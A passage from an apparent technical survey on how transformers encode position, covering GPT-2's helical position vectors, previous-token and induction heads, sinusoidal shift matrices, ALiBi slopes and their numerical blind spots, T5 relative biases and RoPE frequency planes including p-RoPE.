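where $c$ is a constant vector, $r$ is the radius, $\omega$ is the angle between neighbouring positions and $h$ is the rise per position. A step to the next position turns the point by $\omega$ around the axis and moves it $h$ along the axis, wherever it starts. Let $u_i$ be the circular part, $r(\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$, and let $R(\phi)$ be a turn through the angle $\phi$. Then $R(-\omega)\,u_i = u_{i-1}$ for every $i$. If a head's QK matrix applies this rotation to the query, the positional part of its score is proportional to

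$$\big(R(-\omega)\,u_i\big)\cdot u_j = r^2\cos\big((i-1-j)\,\omega\big),$$

which is largest at $j = i-1$. A single matrix therefore finds the previous token at every position, and the head needs no separate rule for each of the 1,023 pairs of neighbours.

Position vectors on a straight line would not allow this. If $p_j = a + jv$, the dot product of any query with $p_j$ changes steadily with $j$, so the highest score always falls at one end of the line. That is enough for some tasks. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) describes a toy transformer with two-dimensional embeddings that has to find the most recent even number in a sequence. Its eight learned position vectors form a ladder, with position 0 at the bottom and position 7 at the top. A head can solve this task by giving later tokens higher scores.

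A slow circle barely separates a position from its neighbours, because a cosine is nearly flat at its peak. In the ALBERT model, the component that turns once over 512 positions gives the target a cosine of 1 and its immediate neighbours 0.99992. The component with 49 turns gives those neighbours 0.82, but it completes a turn about every ten tokens, so a token ten places beyond the target still gets 0.96. At that distance, the cosine of the component with 15 turns has fallen to −0.27. A head that attends to an exact position therefore needs fast components to distinguish the target from its neighbours and slower ones to distinguish it from the repeats.

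### What GPT-2 small's heads do instead

Averaging the rows of GPT-2 small's position table in groups of ten gives ten neighbouring tokens the same position vector. The main previous-token heads' attention patterns stay nearly identical, and the model still completes repeated phrases correctly. Performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100. These heads therefore don't work by rotating the input vectors one step, because that method would fail when ten neighbouring tokens shared a vector.

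The precise order comes from the causal mask. Some early heads spread their attention fairly evenly over all preceding tokens, and their output to the residual stream changes with the number of tokens they can attend to. To isolate this signal, an analyst can fill the context with a single repeated word, so that the tokens' vectors differ only by position. By the third layer, these vectors again form a helix. It lies within about ten degrees of the original helix's three-dimensional space, but it is a different curve, so looking up its vectors in the input table would give the wrong positions.

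Previous-token heads in the third and fourth layers use this new helix, but they don't aim at the previous position. They aim along the curve, in the direction of later positions. For a circle this amounts to turning the query by a quarter turn:

$$\big(R(\pi/2)\,u_i\big)\cdot u_j = r^2\sin\big((j-i)\,\omega\big).$$

Among nearby tokens, this score rises with the position $j$. The mask removes every token after the current one, and the head lowers the scores of the current token and any tokens that match it, so the previous token scores highest.

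This method separates neighbours far better than a peak at the previous position would. Near $j = i$ the sine changes by about $\omega$ per token, while the cosine changes by only $\omega^2/2$ in the first step from its peak. On a circle that turns once in 512 tokens, the sine's change is about 160 times the cosine's. The head typically has trouble finding the previous token when the same token occurs twice in a row, because this method lowers the score of both copies.

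A head in the fifth layer combines the output of these rougher heads. It gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens together, compared with about twice as much for the best earlier heads. Averaging the new position signal in groups of ten badly disrupts a third-layer head but hardly affects this one. Its attention pattern does change when the first four layers cannot attend from every fifth token to the token before it. In one text, GPT-2 small gave "turtle" a 99 per cent probability of coming next, but redirecting this head's attention and doubling its output made "pirate" the most likely continuation, at 65 per cent. Redirecting the attention without doubling the output barely changed the prediction, possibly because later layers also read the earlier heads directly. These tests used few prompts and a single small model, but they intervened on the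 mechanism instead of inferring it from the shape of the table.

### The sinusoidal shift matrix

With a sinusoidal encoding, the rotation from one position to the next is exact and follows from the formula. For one pair of coordinates with frequency $\theta$, the standard rules for the sine and cosine of a sum give

$$\begin{pmatrix}\sin((i+k)\theta)\\ \cos((i+k)\theta)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos k\theta & \sin k\theta\\ -\sin k\theta & \cos k\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\sin i\theta\\ \cos i\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

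The matrix contains the shift $k$ and the frequency $\theta$, but not the starting position $i$. Placing one such block for each frequency along the diagonal of a larger matrix $M_k$ gives

$$p_{i+k} = M_k\,p_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Shifts add, so applying $M_2$ and then $M_3$ is the same as applying $M_5$. The transpose of $M_k$ shifts back by $k$. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a position as "a rotation angle within each frequency plane", not a direction of its own. Every position vector also has the same length, because each pair contributes $\sin^2 + \cos^2 = 1$ to the squared length. In the 2017 transformer, with 512 coordinates, that length is 16.

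The plain dot product of two sinusoidal vectors is the same for a token three places back and one three places ahead. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021), a survey, describes a model called TENER that modifies attention to tell the two directions apart. A standard head can also learn to do so through its QK matrix. If that matrix acts as $M_1$ on the position vectors, then

$$p_i^\top M_1\, p_j = p_i \cdot p_{j+1} = \sum_r \cos\big((i-1-j)\,\theta_r\big),$$

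and the score peaks at the previous token. A head with 64 dimensions cannot reproduce all of $M_1$, because a 512-coordinate encoding has 256 frequencies and the head has room for only 32 of them. With the 32 fastest, the sum is 32 at the previous token and about 26 at the tokens on either side of it.

The sinusoidal formula gives the position directions, so an analyst does not need to find them with PCA, and they are the same in every model that uses the formula. In the first layer, the analyst can compare a head's QK matrix with $M_k$ for different values of $k$ to see which offset the head prefers. The calculation also extends to positions that never occurred in training, while a learned table has no vectors beyond its last position. Ignoring LayerNorm, all this requires only the weights.

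The sinusoidal formula doesn't show which frequencies, if any, a head uses or how strongly it uses them. Training determines the token embeddings, which may or may not overlap with the position directions. A model with sinusoidal vectors could also build a second position signal from the causal mask, as GPT-2 small does. Models that learn their position vectors don't reproduce the formula. Wennberg and Henter found that learned vectors rely more heavily on a few low frequencies than sinusoidal ones do, and Song and Zhong's *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) found the same.

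### Pointer arithmetic and a second route to induction

Elhage and colleagues compare position vectors to addresses for tokens. Because the address is part of the residual stream, a head can copy it from one token to another. A later head can shift the copied address with a matrix such as $M_1$ and match the result against the addresses of other tokens. This is called pointer arithmetic, after the programming term for calculations with stored addresses.

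Pointer arithmetic allows an induction head that works without a previous-token head. In the standard version, a previous-token head marks each token with the identity of the one before it. In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", each word is one token, as is the full stop. Counting from 0, "cat" is at positions 1 and 8, and "sat" is at position 2.

1. In the first layer, a head at the second "cat" attends to the first, because the two tokens match.
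2. The head copies the position vector $p_1$ into the residual stream at position 8.
3. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from this copy and shifts it one place, from $p_1$ to $p_2$.
4. The key at "sat" contains $p_2$, so the head attends to "sat" and raises its score as the next token.

Both versions use two layers and give the same prediction. They differ in where the information from the first layer enters the second. The standard version puts it into the keys, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition, and the alternative puts it into the query, which is Q-composition. An analyst can look for the alternative in the weights. If $C$ is the matrix through which the first head copies a vector, and $m$ is the position of the earlier match, the relevant part of the second head's score is

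$$\frac{(C\,p_m)^\top W_{QK}\,p_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

and in an induction head of this kind it peaks at $j = m+1$ for every $m$.

*induction heads illustrated*, a visual guide to both circuits, reports that the alternative seems to form less easily because the model has to move positional information between tokens and then calculate with it. Averaging may be another obstacle. If "cat" had already occurred at positions 1 and 5, the first head would pass on a mixture of $p_1$ and $p_5$. On a slow circle, the average of two points lies in the direction of their midpoint, so the shifted position would be near 4 instead of 2 or 6. Faster frequencies can restore two separate peaks. The standard circuit avoids this problem because each token that follows a "cat" has its own key.

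The limited evidence from GPT-2 favours the standard circuit. Song and Zhong split the attention scores of several heads into positional and non-positional parts. In the induction head they show, the match between non-positional parts determined the attention to the token after the earlier copy. The "turtle" experiment also fits the standard circuit, since redirecting a previous-token head changed which word the model copied.

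GPT-2 small may use pointer arithmetic in the circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Some heads write information about the position of the first "John" into the residual stream of the second. The researchers who found the circuit suspect that this information is a relative pointer, the distance between the two occurrences of "John", but describe their evidence as slight.

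The possibility that heads copy position vectors between tokens can complicate an analysis even if the model never uses it. If induction still works after every known previous-token head is ablated, the model may be using copied position vectors, or the analyst may have missed some previous-token heads. Elhage and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their small models by adding position vectors only to the inputs of queries and keys, so no head could copy them.

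### LayerNorm and the later layers

LayerNorm mixes position with content even in the first layer, because its divisor depends on both. The positional kernels for GPT-2 small showed that this effect is limited where the position vectors have steady lengths and are nearly orthogonal to the embeddings. Gibson found steady lengths in three GPT-2 models, but only past roughly the first 100 positions, so separating position from content is less accurate at earlier positions. Gibson expects models to also keep lengths steady for position signals they compute themselves, such as a sentence count, but has not tested this.

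In later layers, attention mixes the position vectors of many tokens, and what remains is no longer a row of the original table. Song and Zhong therefore measure position by averaging. At each layer, they take the mean vector at position $t$ over thousands of texts and subtract the overall mean. Each text gets a component in the same way, by averaging over positions, and whatever the averages do not explain goes into a remainder:

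$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $c$ labels the text, $\mu$ is the overall mean, and the other three terms are the position component, the text component and the remainder.

In GPT-2, the position components form a smooth spiral in nearly every layer. They occupy about eleven dimensions on average and are almost orthogonal to the text components. The spiral also appears when the input is computer code, which is unlike GPT-2's usual training text. Later layers must be strengthening or rewriting the position signal rather than passing the original vectors along unchanged, because the average length of the model's vectors grows more than a hundredfold from the first layer to the last.

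Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found a similar wave pattern in GPT-2's middle layers, visible in every pairing of the first six principal components. In a Llama model, which uses RoPE, the early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud. Ning and colleagues could not tell whether the tail and cloud came from RoPE's rotations or from the way attention averages over more and more tokens.

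Song and Zhong measured the size of the position component relative to the centred vectors, using the same web text for each model. It was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.78 in BERT, which both use learned vectors, 0.30 in BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, and 0.14 in Llama 2, which uses RoPE. Position and text also overlapped least in GPT-2 and BERT. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and training data, so the encoding may not be the only cause, but the ordering is what one would expect if an added vector leaves the clearest trace in the residual stream.

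The average leaves out information about individual tokens and any interaction between a token and its position. Song and Zhong found that this remainder was not negligible. In the last few layers, the spiral may also collapse.

### How the learned shape varies

A description of one model's learned position table may not fit another's. The Stanford versions of GPT-2 have shakier helices with more loops than OpenAI's. In OpenAI's models, the vectors for the first 100 or so positions lie partly outside the three main directions, and dropping those positions makes the helix much cleaner. Dropping them in Stanford's models makes little difference.

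The structure of learned position vectors also depends on the training data. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer to add numbers and found that its position vectors had visible breaks, while GPT-2's form a smooth curve. The ten lowest frequencies captured about 50 per cent of the structure in the addition model's vectors and 99 per cent in GPT-2's. Adjacent digits in a sum can have different roles, so a smooth curve may be a poor fit for arithmetic.

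The starting values of learned encodings also affect what they learn, at least outside language. *Learning interpretable positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization* tested this on a two-dimensional reasoning task, a simulated network and a three-dimensional neuroscience dataset. Starting from small random vectors helped the model recover the true spatial arrangement and perform better on new data. It is not yet known whether small starting vectors would give a language model a cleaner helix.

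Researchers could at least compare such shapes on a common scale. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) derives a target geometry from how a corpus's statistics differ between positions, and scores any encoding by how far the distances between its vectors depart from that target. It also proves that, in general, no set of vectors can match the target exactly. A good score would mean that an encoding reflects its training text, but an analyst would still have to find out which parts of the encoding the attention heads use.

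## ALiBi: position as a fixed penalty on distance

ALiBi has no position vectors to plot. Because the designer sets each head's slope before training, an analyst can write down the positional part of every head without opening the model's weights. For a model with $n$ heads per layer, Press and colleagues give the rule

$$m_h = 2^{-8h/n}, \qquad h = 1, \dots, n.$$

Every layer uses the same slopes. The shallowest is always 1/256, while the steepest depends on the number of heads: 1/2 with eight heads, 0.71 with 16 and 0.92 with 64. Press and colleagues chose these values after trying about ten sets by hand, so the slopes don't measure how far apart related words tend to be.

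### Reading a head from its slope

If two tokens match the query equally well, the penalty alone determines how the head divides its attention between them. A token $d$ places further back gets $e^{-m_h d}$ times as much attention as the nearer one, so the weight halves each time the distance grows by

$$d_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{m_h}.$$

The table below gives this distance for each of eight heads. It also gives each head's average attention distance, $1/(e^{m_h}-1)$, in a long text where all tokens match equally well. The last column shows how much higher the content score of a token 100 places back must be than the current token's for both to receive equal attention.

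| Slope | Attention halves every | Average distance | Extra score needed at 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4 tokens | 1.5 tokens | 50 |
| 1/4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 25 |
| 1/8 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 1/16 | 11 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| 1/32 | 22 | 31.5 | 3.1 |
| 1/64 | 44 | 63.5 | 1.6 |
| 1/128 | 89 | 127.5 | 0.8 |
| 1/256 | 177 | 255.5 | 0.4 |

The average distance determines the rest of the positional kernel. *You Need Better Attention Priors* proves that exponential decay has the highest entropy of all the ways to spread attention over a context with a given average distance, meaning it spreads attention as evenly as that average allows. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) treats the same curve as a prior, an estimate of how relevant each position is before the head takes content into account.

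The query-key product in ALiBi does not depend on position, as *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) notes, so changing a slope does not change the head's content matching. Halving a slope roughly doubles the distances in its row, and setting it to zero turns the head into a NoPE head. These effects on the kernel are exact, but the rest of the model was trained with the old attention pattern. In *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024) added ALiBi to a small RoPE model after training, and its word predictions matched human reading times less well. A model trained with ALiBi from the start, without RoPE, matched them better than the original. Adding a penalty to every head is a much larger change than editing one slope, so this experiment is weak evidence of how well a small edit would work.

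### What the slope leaves open

A head's slope determines how quickly its attention would fall with distance if content made no difference, but a strong enough query-key match can outweigh the penalty at any distance. Checking whether this happens requires the trained weights and usually some text to run through the model.

The penalty is always zero at the current token and grows with distance, so no slope can favor the previous token, or the token five places back, over the current one.

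A previous-token head could lower the current token's score through its queries and keys, as the early previous-token heads in GPT-2 small do. Suppose it removed the current token completely and treated all the others alike. The previous token would then get a share of

$$1 - e^{-m_h},$$

which is 39 per cent with a slope of 1/2 and 0.4 per cent with a slope of 1/256. Even the steepest slope in a 64-head model gives only 60 per cent. A head that gives the previous token nearly all its attention needs more help from the query-key product, which can use any position information that earlier layers have written into the residual stream. An analyst looking for previous-token heads should therefore start with the steep slopes, but the slope will not be the whole explanation.

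Evidence from trained models is limited. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Hengyu Li (2026) measured how strongly each head's QK matrix rotates vectors, using the imaginary parts of the matrix's eigenvalues. In BLOOM-1b1, the five strongest previous-token heads had a median rank at the 26th percentile of the model's heads for rotation. In three RoPE models, the median ranks were between the 79th and 89th percentiles. BLOOM's previous-token heads seem not to rely on rotation, which fits a model whose position signal comes from outside the QK matrix. But BLOOM was the only ALiBi model in the comparison, and the measurement cannot show how much these heads rely on the ALiBi slope and how much on content.

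### T5's learned bias

T5's bias separates position from content as cleanly as ALiBi's penalty does, but its values are learned. Each head has 32 of them, according to *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026). Small distances can each have their own value, while larger distances share one with their neighbours. All distances beyond 128 share a single value, so a T5 head cannot use its bias to distinguish a distance of 200 tokens from one of 2,000.

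This bias can favour an exact offset. If the number for the previous token is 8 higher than all the others, that token gets 97 per cent of the kernel even when there are 100 other tokens. The bias can also rise with distance, which ALiBi's never does. *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023) describes one head in a T5 encoder that focuses on nearby tokens and another that focuses on distant ones instead.

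*Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) derives the kernels of a T5 model from its biases alone. The model had done well on SCAN, a test in which models turn short commands into sequences of actions. The paper lists 14 heads that focus mainly on particular relative positions, and notes that others favour distant ones. T5's biases take more numbers to describe than ALiBi's and are available only after training, but they can reveal more of what a head has learned. A strong peak at one token back is good evidence of a previous-token head. A steep ALiBi slope isn't, because the designer sets it before training.

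### Heads in trained ALiBi models

Few researchers have looked directly at the heads of ALiBi language models. Clark and colleagues analysed their own model, which has two layers of four heads, with slopes of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256. Using ten English stories annotated for grammar, they measured how much each head attended from a word to an earlier word that it depends on. Heads with steeper slopes attended more to the links between verbs and their subjects or objects, which are usually close together. For links between pronouns and the words they refer to, which often span longer distances, the 1/16 head scored highest in the second layer.

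Clark and colleagues note that such a comparison would be more arbitrary without ALiBi's mixture of slopes, because nothing else distinguishes the heads before training. With ALiBi, an analyst can compare the heads with slope 1/16 in two separately trained models. The result is weaker evidence of specialisation than it may appear, because heads with steep slopes attend more to nearby words of every kind, so part of the pattern follows from the slopes.

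*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) is the most detailed study of BLOOM's heads. It covers four models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Between 31 and 44 per cent of the models' heads gave most of their attention to the first token. In the 16-head models, these heads were concentrated among the seven with the highest index numbers. Schallon attributes this to steep slopes, but those seven heads have the shallowest slopes in the paper's own list, from 1/32 down to 1/256.

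The arithmetic suggests a simpler explanation, which is that only heads with shallow slopes can easily attend to the first token. If a token is 500 places into a text and all the tokens between it and the first match its query equally well, the first token needs a content score about 7 higher than theirs to get half the attention in a head with a slope of 1/256. In BLOOM's steepest head, its score would have to be about 354 higher.

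Schallon regards these heads as broken and restarted many of them from random weights in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. After retraining, 379 of the model's 384 heads were free of the problem, up from 242. Prediction improved on the training text but worsened on 12 separate test prompts, and extra training on similar text could explain the improvement. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) offers a more benign explanation, in which models use the first token to avoid mixing the other tokens' information too much. On either explanation, the slope is a poor guide to what these heads do. Many heads with slopes like 1/256 attend mostly to one token, although such a slope suggests broad attention over a few hundred.

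### When weights round to zero

Computer arithmetic creates a second problem in interpreting ALiBi heads. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Attention Goes Blind* that ALiBi's penalty grows without limit, but computers round very small positive numbers to zero. Standard softmax code subtracts the highest score from all the others and then exponentiates. If a score is more than about 92 below the highest, the result is exactly zero in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. In 32-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 103.

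Every ALiBi head therefore has a distance beyond which it is effectively blind. Schröder and colleagues mostly calculate this with a limit of 87.3, where numbers begin to lose precision. With content set aside, the distance is

$$\delta_h \approx \frac{87.3}{m_h},$$

or 175 tokens for a slope of 1/2 and about 22,400 for a slope of 1/256. A token with a higher content score remains visible for longer, especially in shallow heads. An extra 10 points adds 20 tokens to the first of these distances and 2,560 to the second.

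The problem affects all models with ALiBi's linear penalty, including BLOOM, MPT, Falcon-RW and Baichuan-13B. Schröder and colleagues measured the share of zero weights in BLOOM, MPT and Falcon-RW, and it closely matched their calculation. In a 16-head layer like that of the smallest BLOOM model, the calculation predicts that a token at position 2,048, the end of the training length, gives exactly zero weight to 36 per cent of the available tokens, averaged over heads. The head with the steepest penalty gives zero weight to tokens beyond a distance of 124, which excludes 88 per cent of the token pairs in a text of that length.

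Schröder and colleagues tested whether this matters by training models with 148 million parameters, five for each design. In one design, they capped the penalty at the limit. The cap made almost no difference to performance on standard benchmarks or on retrieval tasks, in which the model has to repeat a code from earlier in a long text. At this scale, replacing a tiny weight with an exact zero seems to do no harm.

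Another change did help. Schröder and colleagues replaced each distance with its logarithm and adjusted the slopes to suit. On a scale from 0 to 1, retrieval of a code from real documents beyond the training length rose from 0.13 to 0.67, though results varied widely between runs. Since preventing the zeros had no such effect, the improvement probably came from the kernel's new shape. That shape is just as easy to read, because

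$$e^{-m_h \ln(d+1)} = (d+1)^{-m_h},$$

so each head still has one number, which is now the power at which attention falls with distance.

The main risk for an analyst is mistaking a rounding limit for a learned preference. If BLOOM's steepest head ignores a name 500 tokens back, the analyst can't tell from that whether its queries and keys match names. Patching a different key into that position will almost certainly have no effect, because the penalty there is about 354. Schröder and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that steep heads may never learn to use distant tokens, because a weight of exactly zero passes no training signal back to its score. If so, giving such a head a shallower slope would make it attend over distances that did not affect its training.

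A blind head can still be essential to a task that spans long distances. In the small models, with nine heads per layer, Schröder and colleagues disabled one head at a time across all layers and tested retrieval of a passkey from within the training length. The score fell from 0.80 to 0.34 without the shallowest head and to zero without the steepest, but only to 0.75 without the middle one. The steepest head cannot reach most of the passkeys directly. It may help indirectly, for example by providing the previous-token information that induction heads need, but the experiment did not identify its role. Removing it from all 30 layers also damaged the model's general language ability, which could explain some of the drop in retrieval.

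### Can ALiBi express absolute position?

ALiBi gives a head information about the distance between tokens, but not directly about a token's position in the whole input. *What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a toy image model with a single attention layer could infer this position. The input was a fixed 32-by-32 grid of random values, and the layer had to output each cell's horizontal and vertical position as smooth ramps across the grid. It succeeded with learned, sinusoidal and rotary encodings but failed with ALiBi and NoPE.

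Symmetry helps explain ALiBi's failure. The layer had no causal mask, and the penalty depends on a cell's distance but not its direction. A cell near the left edge therefore has the same set of penalties as its mirror image near the right edge, and only the random content could distinguish the two. RoPE's rotations depend on direction, so they can break the symmetry.

Larger image models gave similar results. Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced the encodings in two of them, DINOv2 and DINOv3, with ALiBi and then fine-tuned the models. Before the change, probes recovered position from the models' outputs with $R^2$ scores of 0.86 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Afterward, both scores fell below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average position. They also removed the four most positional channels from the training target, but the choice of encoding still made a difference, because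 a version of DINOv2 fine-tuned the same way with a sinusoidal encoding learned the position signal again.

This result does not extend to language models, because their causal mask breaks the symmetry between left and right. Song and Zhong found a position component in BLOOM's residual stream, so an analyst who knows all of BLOOM's slopes still has to look for position signals that the model computes itself.

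## Rotary encoding: position as a rotation of queries and keys

Before training, an analyst knows the full positional kernel of each ALiBi head, but only how fast each plane turns in a RoPE head. Heads with the same base and dimension have the same set of speeds, and training determines how strongly a head uses each plane and at what distance that plane's contribution peaks. A rotary head can therefore attend to one exact offset, ignore position almost entirely, or do something in between. Analysts have to measure how each head behaves because the architecture doesn't show it.

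### How several planes pick out one offset

In a head with 64 dimensions and the original base of 10,000, the fastest plane turns 1 radian per token, and the next two turn about 0.75 and 0.56. If the queries and keys are angled so that every plane contributes most when the key is one token back, and the planes are equally strong, each contributes in proportion to $\cos((i-j-1)\,\theta_r)$.

| Tokens back | Plane at 1 radian | Plane at 0.75 | Plane at 0.56 | Sum |
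|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 2.12 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.21 | −0.97 | −0.22 |
| 26 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 2.06 |

With the fastest plane alone, the previous token and the one seven back would score almost the same, because moving six tokens further back rotates that plane through almost a full turn. The second plane's contribution is negative at seven back, which separates the two. Both planes nearly peak together again at 26 tokens back, after almost four turns of the first and three of the second, but the third plane's contribution is then close to zero. Each added plane makes such coincidences rarer.

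Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, built a previous-token head of this kind by hand, using all 32 planes. The construction needs one component of the residual stream to have the same value for every token. The key weights read only that component, so all tokens get the same key. The query weights read it too, turn the result back by one step and multiply it by a constant $\alpha$. The dot product with a token $n$ places from the target is then

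$$\alpha \sum_{r} \cos(n\,\theta_r).$$

At the previous token this is $32\alpha$, and at the tokens on either side it is about $30.9\alpha$. The two fastest planes contribute about two thirds of this difference, and the slower half of the planes contribute about a ten-thousandth. After the usual division by $\sqrt{64}$, the previous token gets only about four times as much attention as either neighbour when $\alpha = 10$, but several hundred thousand times as much when $\alpha = 100$. Wendler notes that real previous-token heads usually resemble the $\alpha = 100$ case.

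The standard angles never bring a plane back exactly to its starting point, so no other offset matches the target perfectly. In a long enough text, though, some will come close. In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) prove that standard RoPE can imitate an exact look-back of $k$ steps only while the target's score exceeds the others by a margin that depends on the computer's numerical precision. They also trained small models on artificial languages. When the task required looking back one step, RoPE models stayed perfect up to greater lengths than NoPE models at six of seven bases, but they did worse than NoPE models at every base when the task required checking whether something had occurred anywhere earlier.

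### Fast and slow planes in Gemma 7B

A head could use the same construction to favour the token 26 places back over every nearer one. This contradicts a common explanation that RoPE succeeds because it makes attention decay with distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, prove that for any nonzero query and any distance, some key makes the score peak at exactly that distance. The decay that Su and colleagues described appears when all queries and keys are the same constant vector. Rotating identical vectors can only reduce their match because they start out aligned, but vectors that start out misaligned can become aligned as the distance grows. If the entries of queries and keys are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance.

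These results show that RoPE does not guarantee decay, but not whether trained heads decay, because trained queries and keys are neither constant nor random. Barbero and colleagues examined a trained model, Gemma 7B, whose heads have 256 dimensions and so 128 planes. They measured the lengths of the query and the key within each plane, since the product of the two lengths is the most that the plane can add to the score. When these lengths were averaged over ten Shakespeare quotations and the 16 heads of each layer, they were by far the greatest in the slowest planes. In the fast planes, they were noticeable mainly in the first and last layers. Value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern, so the rotation is the likely cause. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with these.

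The heads that did use the fastest planes were positional. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out, one attending to the current token and the other to the previous token, apparently regardless of what the tokens are. Their queries and keys closely resemble a construction that Barbero and colleagues use to prove that a RoPE head can make such a pattern arbitrarily sharp. They also prove that a NoPE head cannot, because it gives copies of the same vector equal scores.

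The slow planes hardly change the score over ordinary distances, so they suit matching content. In many heads, a few slow planes have much longer vectors than the rest, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that the model uses these to carry information about meaning. They also describe a head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, as when "m" attends to the apostrophe in "I'm", and otherwise attends to the marker at the beginning of the text. They think the fast planes detect that the apostrophe is in the previous position, while a band of slow planes provides the default attention to the marker. Vector lengths give only an upper bound on what a plane contributes, so this account of the head is plausible but not established.

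### Removing the slowest rotations

Even the slowest planes rotate significantly over a very long text. With the original base, the slowest plane in a large head completes about two turns in 128,000 tokens, so a match that raises the score nearby lowers it about 31,000 tokens away. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating plane cannot reliably attend to a chosen token once the text is long enough. Raising the base to 500,000, as Llama 3 does, reduces the slowest plane's rotation over the same distance to about a twenty-fifth of a turn.

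Barbero and colleagues' alternative, p-RoPE, keeps the rotation in the fastest fraction $p$ of the planes and leaves the slower ones unrotated. Setting $p = 1$ gives ordinary RoPE, and $p = 0$ gives NoPE. They trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch with a context of 8,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Encoding | Wikipedia text | FlanV2 instructions |
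|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| p-RoPE, fastest 75% rotated | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| p-RoPE, fastest 25% rotated | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Slowest 75% rotated | 4.459 | 6.468 |

The version that rotates only the fastest 75 per cent of the planes did best on both datasets, but its lead over ordinary RoPE was only half a per cent on one and almost nothing on the other. Stopping the fastest quarter instead did slightly better than RoPE on Wikipedia text but worse on FlanV2. The experiment shows that a model can do without the slowest rotations at this text length. It is weaker evidence that those rotations do harm, an effect Barbero and colleagues expected to be clearer in longer texts.

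p-RoPE has since reached a widely used family of models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that use it with $p = 0.25$ in the layers that attend to the whole text and ordinary RoPE in the layers that attend only nearby. The reasons given are long contexts and lower memory use, but the change also helps an analyst. In a p-RoPE head, the score separates exactly into two parts,

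$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\Big(\sum_{r\ \text{unrotated}} q_i^{(r)} \cdot k_j^{(r)} \;+\; \sum_{r\ \text{rotated}} q_i^{(r)} \cdot R\big((j-i)\theta_r\big)\,k_j^{(r)}\Big),$$

where $q_i^{(r)}$ and $k_j^{(r)}$ are the parts of the query and key in plane $r$. For fixed residual-stream vectors, the first sum expresses the same preference between two tokens at every distance. In Gemma 4's global layers it covers three quarters of the planes.

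### Scoring every head, one plane at a time

To examine all of a model's heads rather than a few striking ones, Urrutia and colleagues turned their block-swapping test into scores. They gave a 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's favourite colour. They then swapped pairs of sentences and compared the average attention to each block of text before and after the swap. A head's positional score is high if its attention stays at the same positions, and its symbolic score is high if its attention moves with the sentences.

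Heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, and those in later layers high symbolic ones. The balance also depended on which sentence the question was about. Symbolic behaviour predominated for the first sentence and gradually became less dominant for sentences nearer the end. It is therefore safest to report a label such as "positional head" with the kind of text used to measure it.

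A RoPE score is a sum over planes, so Urrutia and colleagues could also score each plane separately, as if it were a small head. Slow planes behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally, and they found the same relationship in models from the Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families. The fastest planes often scored high on both measures, which happens when attention is nearly uniform. This seems to conflict with Barbero's finding that positional heads rely on the fastest planes. The averaging may explain the difference. Each sentence has about six tokens, and the fastest plane completes a turn in about that many, so averaging over a sentence would hide a preference for one exact position.

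To test whether the frequencies cause the behaviour, Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with a single head and a single rotation speed. In the index task, the input is a list of symbols followed by a number, and the model must output the symbol at that position. In the retrieval task, the input is a list of symbols paired with numbers, followed by one of the symbols, and the model must output the matching pair. Models with slow rotation learned the index task poorly, and those with fast rotation learned the retrieval task poorly. Because the researchers set the speed before training, this is stronger evidence than a correlation in a finished model, although the models are tiny.

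The index task also limits how fast the plane can rotate. In a list of $n$ symbols, an angle above $2\pi/n$ per token takes the plane through more than one turn, so more than one position can receive the highest score. For 100 symbols, the limit is about 0.063 radians per token. The successful models learned keys that all pointed in one direction and queries whose angles encoded the requested position. One plane of a head in Gemma-2 had a very similar arrangement.

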